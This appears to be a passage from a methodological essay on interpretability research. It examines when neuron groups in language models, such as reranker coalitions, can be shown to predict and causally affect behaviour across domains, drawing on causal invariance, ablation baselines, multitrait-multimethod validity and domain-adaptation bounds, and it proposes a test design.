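In this example, the method discards *P* alone and *P* together with *C*. It keeps both *C* alone and the empty set, because *Y* has the same distribution in both domains. No variable belongs to both remaining sets, so the method rules out *P* without identifying *C* as a cause. It would need a second change to identify *C*. If *C* had a variance of 4 on biomedical questions, the variance of *Y* would rise to 17, and the method would discard the empty set and keep only *C*.

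The method depends on how the domains differ. If the copying error had a variance of 1 in both domains and nothing else changed, the slope on *P* would be 0.83 in both, and *P* would look as invariant as *C*. An intervention would still distinguish them, since raising *C* by 1 raises *Y* by 2 and raising *P* does not change *Y*. Peters and colleagues had in mind fields where such experiments are infeasible. In a language model they are easy, so researchers have little reason to rely on invariance alone.

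A group that is a cause can also fail the test. The guarantee applies to the complete set of direct causes, and a dozen neurons in the middle of a network are almost never the complete set. Suppose another group, *D*, also has a variance of 1 and adds directly to the output, so that *Y* = 2*C* + *D* + *N*. If *C* and *D* have a correlation of 0.5 on web searches and 0 on biomedical questions, the slope on *C* alone falls from 2.5 to 2, although *C* has the same effect on *Y* in both domains. The method also assumes that the new domain doesn't affect the outcome directly. The constant neuron in the opening example violated this assumption when it fell to 0 and shifted every score.

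The number of possible sets is a practical obstacle, since 40 candidate groups have more than a trillion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest narrowing the candidates first, for instance with a penalised regression. This works only if the regression keeps all the true causes, but the penalty can arbitrarily drop one of two similar neurons, as it did in the search for H-neurons.

### The same causal contribution

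A group makes the same causal contribution in both domains if the same change to its activity has the same effect on the output. Zeroing the group is not enough to test this, because the result depends on both how active the group is and how strongly the output responds to it. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of activation in both domains, but the average activation is 3 on web searches and 1 on biomedical questions. Zeroing then lowers the output by 6 on web searches and by 2 on biomedical questions, although the group works the same way in both. Zeroing can also produce equal drops when the group works differently, since an activation of 6 with an effect of 1 per unit would also give a drop of 6. Raising and lowering the activations by several fixed amounts would separate the two factors.

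Equal effects could have two other explanations. The group may supply a constant signal, like the neurons in the capital-city study. If so, replacing its activations with those from other inputs should change little. Or the ablation may put the network in a state so unusual that it would do badly at any task. Ablating random groups with similar activations and testing unrelated tasks would help to detect this general damage.

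Average effects can conceal differences too. A change that raises every score by 2 has the same average effect as one that raises half the scores by 4 and leaves the rest alone. According to Joshi and colleagues, intervention experiments support claims about averages over the tested prompts, while claims about a single prompt are counterfactual and much harder to verify. A model, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can be run twice on exactly the same input, but the experimenter must still decide what else to hold fixed. If later components compensate for the change, the neuron group's effect depends on whether the experiment holds those components fixed.

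The effect may also arise differently from how the researchers suppose. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components include all the relevant causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. They describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching along a direction that seemed to encode a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. The first result therefore did not show that the model used the original direction.

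Lin and Liu conclude that "validation is not identification". They found no section stating such assumptions in any of the ten papers they audited. They report the same for a larger set of 30 papers, but that result is weak because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

### The same content

A group of neurons may respond to different things in two domains even if it has the same effect in both. For example, a one-unit increase in its activation might raise the relevance score by 2 in both domains, while the activation depends on query coverage in web searches and on technical vocabulary in biomedical questions. Showing that the group represents the same thing in both domains therefore requires evidence of both what activates it and how its activation affects the rest of the model.

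A direct test would patch the group's activations from one domain into the other. For example, one could take them from a web passage that covers the whole query and insert them into a biomedical example where the passage covers little of it. If the group represents coverage in both domains, the score should change as if the biomedical passage covered more of its query. Bayat Makou and colleagues did a similar swap between rare and common words, but with the whole running sum instead of one group.

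Sometimes a surface cue explains the result better. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that appears to detect a word's part of speech but uses its frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether a model's explanation of its answer is influenced by the cue that produced the answer. It notes that the cue may be easy to identify from the early layers simply because its words are in the prompt. The same would be true in any domain, so successful transfer would not rule this explanation out.

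A neuron group can pass even intervention tests if it tracks a cue that correlates with the content in both domains. Long passages tend to contain more of the query's words, in medicine as well as on the web, so a group that tracks length would predict coverage in both. If the model uses length as a shortcut for relevance, patching the group would also change the score in both domains. Telling length from coverage requires short passages that cover the whole query and long ones that cover little of it.

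A group's label may also change just because two labels fit almost equally well. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by resampling the labelling data many times to produce a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a statistical guarantee on the chance that the set contains the true one. If a group's sets for web and biomedical text both contained query coverage, a change in the top label would be weak evidence that the group's concept had changed. The resampling would have to be done separately in each domain, because resampling web searches can't reveal a concept that occurs only in medical text.

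### When transfer everywhere counts against an interpretation

Psychologists faced a similar problem in deciding what their tests measure. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test must agree with independent measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and must not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

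They recommended measuring several traits with several methods, because every score reflects both the trait and the method. Two measures of one trait should correlate substantially even when the methods differ. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits, even when the same method measures both. The traits should also correlate with each other in a similar pattern whichever methods are used.

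A test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s failed these requirements. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. With the subtests of a test of general mental alertness, they correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 when the subtests were of the same type and at 0.29 to 0.40 when they were of different types. This comparison gives no reason to think that social intelligence is separate from general ability, although the first set of correlations alone might suggest a common trait.

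For neuron groups, the supposed function replaces the trait, and the domain or question format replaces the method. A group should matter where the model uses the group's function and matter little elsewhere. Suppose researchers claim that two groups each compare a passage with a query, and that ablating the groups lowers performance by the following percentages.

| | Relevance, web | Relevance, biomedical | Addition | Grammar |
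|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Group 2 transfers better between the relevance domains, but its interpretation is less credible. Comparing passages with queries doesn't help a model add numbers, so the ablation probably removes something that all four tasks need, or damages the network in general.

The same reasoning applies to readouts. A hallucination detector that predicts the length of an answer as well as its truth may be detecting length. Vaddi and Vaddi's readouts transferred best between law and science, the only two multiple-choice datasets. Campbell and Fiske would expect this if the readouts had partly measured the format.

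They also place reliability and validity on a continuum, where agreement between methods is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar and of validity if they are very different. By this standard, the TREC results of Chowdhury and colleagues are closer to evidence of reliability, because the new queries were web searches like the old ones.

The discriminant test also has limits. Researchers have to specify in advance where the model does not use the function, and for a large model they may not know. If a group's supposed function is general, such as controlling how confident the model's answers are, predicting behaviour in every domain does not count against it. Campbell and Fiske also note that whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the tester's purpose. For example, neurons that detect a multiple-choice format would be a nuisance in a study of hallucination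 but the main finding in a study of formats.

### A real unit of the model

Showing that a group is a real unit requires comparing it with other ways of dividing up the neurons. If the group is a real unit, replacing some members with similar neurons, splitting it or merging it with another group should make it worse at whatever it supposedly does, and repeated searches should return roughly the same group. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that their coalitions do better than clusters and random groups, but they did not compare a coalition with a slightly altered version of itself.

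If researchers try several search methods, layers and group sizes and then choose the grouping that transfers best, its lead over the others is partly luck. Testing the groupings on fresh data would give a fairer estimate of that lead. But even a grouping that reliably transfers may be one of many that transfer equally well, like the interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models.

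Cavus and colleagues draw this distinction for H-neurons. They found that the neurons could detect hallucinations but that the set was not uniquely localised, and they say their results refine the original claims without refuting them. So the neurons may be useful predictors without being the model's "hallucination neurons".

Switching from neurons to autoencoder features does not solve the problem. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Features in the larger autoencoder could also be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. The apparent units therefore depended on the size of autoencoder the researchers chose.

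An interpretable neuron may not be useful to the model. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), neurons that responded selectively to one concept seemed a promising basis for interpretation until research by Leavitt and Morcos linked them to worse performance. The paper concludes that their selectivity was a side effect of training.

Whether a neuron group has to be a real unit depends on how it is used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can use any recombination of the activations that keeps the two classes separable. Steering needs the right set of dimensions for a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge needs its individual elements. An arbitrary grouping could therefore work well in a monitor but might be a poor guide to which weights to edit.

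Some researchers would go further and judge interpretability entirely by its practical results. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and colleagues, who recommend choosing test tasks where success would be progress towards the ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that researchers must find a unique grouping of neurons. More varied tests might rule out those explanations and still leave several equally useful groupings.

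### Comparing mechanisms across models

If a group is a real unit and not an accident of one training run, one might expect to find a counterpart in a retrained model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would make it the "same" mechanism and proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Functional:** the mechanisms do the same job.
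- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they are in similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls functional correspondence the most important kind. Trott's example of a test for it is to remove each circuit from its model and check whether the models' behaviour changes in a similar way.

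To try out the framework, Trott studied attention heads that mostly attend to the previous token. He measured them at 16 points during training in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds per size. The heads began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in their development. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

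Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what happens when they are removed. His case study therefore supports a developmental correspondence but does not test the functional one, which he thinks is probably the only one strictly necessary. In reply to objections, he argues that the other correspondences would still be useful even if function alone could establish that two circuits are the same, because they strengthen confidence in the match and help describe how models differ. He also argues that researchers would still need concepts to organise the results even if automated searches could analyse every new model.

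Later studies give mixed evidence on how far mechanisms correspond between models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows Trott's advice by repeating its experiments with other random seeds of Pythia-14M and in the larger Pythia-410M. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that two models of computer code have circuits for the same concepts but differ in where and how they process them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that models with about a billion parameters can have the same ability through different mechanisms. The lack of an exact counterpart in another model is therefore weak evidence against a neuron group.

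Trott's framework concerns different models, but it also clarifies what can count as evidence of transfer across domains. When researchers keep a group of neurons fixed within one model, its position, weights and training history are the same whatever text the model processes, so these similarities can't support a claim of transfer. Only what the group does and how it interacts with other active components can differ.

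### What a failed transfer means

R² can be lower in a new domain even if nothing inside the model works differently. In the example above, *C* predicts the output with an R² of 0.80. If the variance of *C* were 0.25 in the new domain instead of 1, R² would fall to 0.50, even though the output still rose by 2 for each unit of *C*. It also helps to check that the model can do the task in the new domain, because if it can't, there may be no working mechanism there to find.

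When those checks rule out both problems, four explanations remain, and comparing a refitted readout with an ablation helps to distinguish them.

| Explanation | Refitted readout in the new domain | Ablation in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted readout | Works again | Same effect as before |
| Redundancy | Usually works | Little effect unless the backups are ablated too |
| Several roles | Works partly | Changes the intended behaviour and others |
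| Domain-bound mechanism | Usually fails | Little effect even without the backups |

**A shifted readout** is the least serious problem. As with the echo neuron, refitting the readout on a few labelled examples from the new domain may be enough to fix it.

When neuron groups are redundant, one group's activity can predict a model's behaviour even if ablating that group changes little. Suppose one group scores passages on web searches, and a second group carries the same signal on biomedical questions. Ablating the first group then barely changes the scores on biomedical questions, although its activity still predicts them. The first group matters for web searches, but not for biomedical questions as long as the second group is intact.

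A neuron with several roles can appear to have only one if the data used to find it involve only one. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of query coverage and the amount of medical jargon. On web passages without jargon, it correlates perfectly with coverage. If coverage and jargon vary independently and with equal variance on biomedical passages, the correlation falls to 0.71. A readout could still recover coverage by subtracting the activation of another neuron that tracks only jargon. Ablating the neuron is less selective because it removes both signals.

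**A domain-bound mechanism** is the most interesting explanation and needs the most evidence. The model has to succeed in the new domain while the original group neither predicts nor affects its output there, even after researchers disable the likely backups. The case is stronger if a group found in the new domain also fails in the old one, as happened with seven of the pairs Rai and colleagues tested.

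## What conditions must hold, and what would a sound test look like?

A domain-bound mechanism is only one reason transfer can fail. For a neuron group to predict behaviour in a new domain, the model has to use the same computation in both domains. The group's activations have to stay in the range where researchers fitted the readout, and the output has to depend on them in the same way. Ablation needs a baseline that means the same thing in both domains. The model's weights also have to be the same as when researchers found the group.

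### What has to stay the same

Suppose a coalition of neurons in a reranker counts how many of the query's words appear in the passage. On web searches, this count is a good guide to relevance. But the best passage for a biomedical question about heart attacks may use only the term "myocardial infarction", so the reranker has to recognise synonyms. If other neurons do that, the coalition can still count shared words correctly while the reranker's score depends on it much less.

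Ablating the coalition in the new domain would reveal this change, provided ablation had a clear effect in the old one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), ablating selected attention heads in 59 models left accuracy on familiar inputs perfect and changed accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by less than one percentage point on average. The effects were similar only because the heads had little influence on accuracy in either setting.

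A readout can also fail in a new domain even if the model computes its output in the same way. Suppose the output equals 3 plus the group's activation until the activation reaches 4, then stays at 7. A linear readout fitted on web passages with activations between 1 and 4 would predict their outputs perfectly. If biomedical passages push the activation to 8, the readout will predict 11 but the model will output 7, because the linear relationship holds only up to an activation of 4.

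Sometimes the relation between the information in a model and the correctness of its answers changes across datasets. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 readouts to predict how reliable a model's answers are, using training data increasingly different from the test data. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a readout of a middle layer scored 0.63 on short answers when the training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 in the three settings with larger shifts. Yet linear readouts trained on each dataset separately did well. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information was still there but its relation to correctness had changed.

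In ablation, it is difficult to choose what should replace the group's activations. Mean ablation uses an average from a reference dataset, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes for attention heads, and that average may not suit the new domain. If the average activation is 3 on web searches and 1 on biomedical questions, using the web average would raise the typical biomedical activation from 1 to 3. The experiment would then measure the effect of strengthening the signal, although the researchers meant to remove it.

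The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters more when average activations are further from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above in five models whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.54 in GPT-2, where many averages are not close to zero. Checking a group's average activation in each domain is therefore a quick first step. Li and Subramani mention another option, optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model least.

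Chowdhury and colleagues reset neurons to their pre-fine-tuning weights. This method needs no reference dataset, because the old weights compute the replacement activations from the same input. But fine-tuning on web searches may have changed these neurons' activations less on medical text than on web searches. Resetting them would then do less damage on medical text, even if the model used them in the same way for both.

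The last condition is that the model's weights haven't changed since the group was found. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task, so a neuron that learned to measure query coverage in one model may have kept its old role at the same position in another. After any further fine-tuning, researchers have to check the group again or run a new search. A new search can show that the method still works, but it doesn't test the old group.

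### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from a source domain *S* to a target domain *T*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here *h* is the classifier, and ε is the share of inputs it gets wrong. The theorem covers only yes-or-no classification. To apply it to a reranker, one could have the readout predict whether the model's score is above some cut-off.

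The first term, ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*), is the readout's error on the discovery domain. It corresponds to a prerequisite for the other conditions, that the group's activations predict the output at all.

The divergence *d* represents the condition on range. It measures how much the inputs differ between the domains, counting only differences that could affect classifiers of the type in question. Two such classifiers disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair of classifiers. If each classifier compares the same activation with its own threshold, two of them disagree whenever the activation falls between their thresholds. Suppose 5% of web passages and 35% of biomedical passages have an activation between 4 and 8, and no other interval has a larger gap. Half the divergence is then 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

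Researchers can estimate this without any labels by training another classifier to tell the two domains apart. In the example, the best rule is to guess "biomedical" whenever the activation is between 4 and 8. This rule is wrong for 5% of web passages and 65% of biomedical ones, which again gives 1 − 0.05 − 0.65 = 0.30.

The third term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of this type can achieve on the two domains together:

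$$\lambda=\min_{h'}\,\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\bigr]$$

It stands for the condition that the relation between activation and output is the same in both domains, because if the relation differs too much, no single readout fits both. It also covers part of the first condition. If the model stops using what the group measures, and nothing else keeps the group's activation related to the output, no readout of the group can predict the output in the new domain.

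If the source error is 0.08, half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.05, the bound is 0.43. The actual error could be far lower, since the bound describes the worst case.

A small divergence is not enough without a small λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example that can be adapted to activations. Suppose the activations on web searches are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and every score is low. On biomedical questions, they are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and every score is high. No activation occurs in both domains, so technically the same rule links activations to scores in both. Thresholds can also barely distinguish the two sets of activations. But a readout that learned "always low" on web searches is wrong about every biomedical question. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can rule out such failures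 without labelled examples from the new domain.

Researchers lack those labels in most applications. In interpretability, however, if a readout predicts the model's own score, researchers can get the label for any new passage by running the model once. They can therefore measure the readout's error in the new domain directly, an advantage that the two papers do not discuss. If the readout fails, the separate terms help to explain why, since a large divergence suggests a problem with the range and a large λ suggests a problem with the relation.

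The theorem does not cover ablation, so it guarantees nothing about the baseline. It also has no separate term for changes in weights. Fine-tuning can alter both the activations and the outputs, and so affect all three terms.

### Perfect correlation and an R² of zero

As with the echo neuron, a frozen readout can fail in a new domain while its predictions still correlate highly with the model's scores. For example, if the scores for four passages are 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the readout predicts 3, 5, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1 but every prediction is 1 too high. The mean squared error and the variance of the scores are both 1, so R² is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

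The following identity shows where R² is lost:

$$R^2=r^2-\Bigl(r-\frac{s_p}{s_o}\Bigr)^2-\Bigl(\frac{b}{s_o}\Bigr)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation, *s<sub>p</sub>* and *s<sub>o</sub>* are the standard deviations of the predictions and the outputs, and *b* is the average error. The second term penalises a readout that is too steep or too flat, and the third penalises a uniform shift. In the example, R² is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The same shift would give an R² of 0.75 if the scores had a variance of 4, and −3 if they had a variance of 0.25. A report on transfer should therefore give all three terms.

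*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports a similar result for readouts that predict where a place is, or when a person lived, from a model's activations. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained the readouts without a whole country, state or decade, the readouts put the missing points in roughly the right direction relative to the others but not in the right absolute position.

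### A grid of tasks and domains

The existing test of the hedonic-games coalitions covered only web searches and never tried a coalition found on one task on another. A better test would find a coalition on one task in one domain, keep its set of neurons fixed, and measure it on several tasks in several domains. Some of those combinations should be cases where the coalition is expected to fail.

Query coverage (CQTR) is a good task for discovery because it needs no human labels. Researchers could fine-tune one model on coverage and two other tasks, such as relevance and passage length, using a word in the prompt to select the task. This would keep the weights the same throughout. They would search for coalitions using only coverage on MS MARCO, choose one by its results on unused MS MARCO queries, and then freeze its membership and readout.

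| Task | Web searches | Biomedical, finance, news, tweets, arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Query coverage | Discovery | Should predict and matter |
| Relevance | Should matter somewhat | Should matter somewhat |
| Passage length | Should do neither | Should do neither |

The new domains could come from the BEIR datasets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends testing under deliberately different conditions, including some chosen to make the method fail. Argument retrieval could be one of these, since the reranker tested on BEIR did worse than BM25 on it. The relevance row is the hardest to predict because coverage is only one of several signs of relevance, so it is better treated as exploratory.

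The length row tests whether the coalition is specific to coverage. Because length and coverage usually rise together, researchers would need equal numbers of short and long passages at both low and high coverage.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a clear contrast between mathematical and general tasks, though for attention heads rather than neurons. Zeroing five heads selected with GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 41% on those problems, 60% on arithmetic and only 1% on general tasks. With mean ablation, the reductions were 36%, 55% and 1%.

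The comparison should also run in the other direction. For the rerankers, this would mean finding a coalition for passage length and testing it on coverage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results in both directions for the most important 0.1% of neurons for each kind of task. In the clearest case with zero ablation, removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, while removing other tasks' neurons lowered it by 0.3. Removing that task's neurons lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 0.7 points. In the weakest case, the three drops were 1.5, 0.8 and 0.6 points.

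### What to compare the coalition with

A good result in the coverage row could have several explanations other than the coalition being a meaningful group. Each comparison below rules out one of them, except the whole-layer readout, which helps explain a failure.

| Comparison | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| 999 random groups of the same size from the same layer | Any group of this size would do as well |
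| The best single neuron, chosen on web searches | One neuron does all the work |
| A readout that uses only the text | The output is predictable without looking inside the model |
| A readout of the whole layer | If the coalition fails, that the layer contained nothing useful |
| Activations from content-matched passages | The coalition only supplies a constant signal |

Many random groups are necessary because a coalition with no special role would beat a single random group half the time, but would beat all 999 random groups only once in 1,000 tries. Ablating random groups can also do a fair amount of damage. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.9% on average, while ablating random units lowered it by 5.8%.

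The coalition has to outperform the text-only readout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this idea to Gurnee and Tegmark's readouts by predicting each location from short letter sequences in the place's name. For places in New York City, the paper concludes that the published scores cannot distinguish an internal map of the city from these spelling cues. For coverage, the text-only readout could use passage length and letter sequences, but not the overlap between query and passage, because calculating that overlap would calculate the answer.

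Simple alternatives can be hard to beat. Stacey and colleagues found that, on short answers, the probability Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57, with no trained readout needed. Only one trained method beat this after a change of training data, and only in the mildest of the four shifts. Of the papers they surveyed, 46% left out strong untrained baselines and 61% left out strong trained ones.

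If the coalition fails in a new domain, the whole-layer readout helps explain why. If a frozen whole-layer readout works on biomedical questions but the coalition's readout does not, the search probably missed neurons that matter there. If both fail but a whole-layer readout refitted on biomedical questions works, the relation between activations and output has changed throughout the layer.

The content-matched control should take its replacement activations from a passage of the same length and domain as the original. The model's estimate of coverage should rise if the replacement passage covers more of its query than the original does, and should hardly change if it covers the same share. A group with a constant signal would fail the first test but pass the second.

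If an ablation has little effect in a new domain, other components may have taken over the ablated components' role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding such backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement values, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's method, which considers heads in combination, achieved 0.94 to 0.97. Researchers could use a similar method to find the coalition's likely backups, then ablate the coalition and the backups together.

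### Why domains are the unit of evidence

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, and each TREC query comes with hundreds of passages. The repeated runs and many passages make the estimate for web searches more precise, but they do not show how much the result would change in another domain, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times does not show how a drug affects other patients.

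The standard error of an average effect over *D* domains, with *n* queries in each, makes the difference clear:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma^2}{D\,n}}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between domains, and σ is the standard deviation between queries within a domain. If τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.2, the standard error with three domains and 43 queries in each is 0.034. A hundred times as many queries per domain would reduce it only to 0.029, while five times as many domains would reduce it to 0.015.

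The simplest test counts the domains in which the coalition beats a chosen rival, such as the best single neuron. If neither is better in general, each domain is like a coin flip. The coalition would then have a one in eight chance of winning three domains out of three, which is far too likely to count as strong evidence. Its chance of winning five out of five would be one in 32, or about 3%. Its chance of winning at least four out of five would be 6/32, or 19%, so in a test with five domains the coalition must win all five. With eight domains, seven wins would be enough, because the chance of winning at least seven is 3.5%.

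This calculation assumes that the domains are independent, but two collections of biomedical questions are closer to one domain than two. It also assumes that researchers chose the coalition using only web searches. If they test ten unrelated coalitions that are no better than their rivals, there is a 27% chance that at least one wins in all five domains. To support a claim about the method in general, researchers could test a random sample of coalitions and report how many pass.

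Even five wins leave much uncertain about other domains. A coalition that beats its rival in only 55% of all domains would win five out of five about 5% of the time. Results also depend on the size of the shift between training and test data. One method that Stacey and colleagues tested in Llama scored 0.59 on short answers after training on a range of other datasets and −0.14 after training on a single dataset for the same task. According to their survey, 54% of papers that test such readouts consider only one type of shift.

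### Confirming, limiting or refuting the claim

Researchers should decide what counts as success before seeing any results. Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the exact quantity a study estimates and the intervention it uses. For ablation, that quantity could be the average increase in error on coverage after resetting the coalition's neurons to their pre-fine-tuning weights. The limits below are judgement calls, and other values would be defensible.

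The results would **confirm** that the coalition predicts and affects behaviour across domains if all of the following held in each of the five new domains:

- The frozen readout keeps at least half of the R² it had on unused web queries, and beats both the best single neuron and the text-only readout.
- Ablating the coalition does more damage to coverage than ablating 95% of the random groups.
- Activations from content-matched passages move the output in the expected direction.
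- The damage to passage length, as a share of the model's original performance, is less than a fifth of the damage to coverage.

A test that required no loss of accuracy in a new domain would be too strict. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds readouts that recognise ungrammatical sentences well beyond the grammatical rule they were trained on. But readouts trained and tested on the same rule were still more accurate, by an average of 14% at one position in the sentence and 7% at another.

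Several results would limit the claim without refuting it. If the readout works only after refitting, the claim does not extend to a frozen monitor. If the coalition predicts the behaviour but ablating it does not change that behaviour, even with the backups removed, the coalition is a useful indicator but the model does not depend on it. If one neuron does as well as the whole coalition, the finding holds for that neuron, and the grouping adds nothing. If the coalition passes in only three or four of the five domains, the claim should name them. Even a coalition that works in 80% of domains would pass in all five only about a third of the time.

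The results would refute the claim if the coalition passed in at most one of the five domains, even though the model still estimated coverage well in those domains and a whole-layer readout still worked. A coalition that works in 80% of domains would pass in so few less than 1% of the time. The claim that the coalition is specific to coverage would fail if ablating it damaged length estimates as much as coverage estimates, even if everything else transferred.

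If the model itself can't estimate coverage in some domain, the result there is not evidence either way. Researchers should replace that domain with another from a list they drew up in advance. A model could well fail like this, since two of the published models made large errors on coverage.
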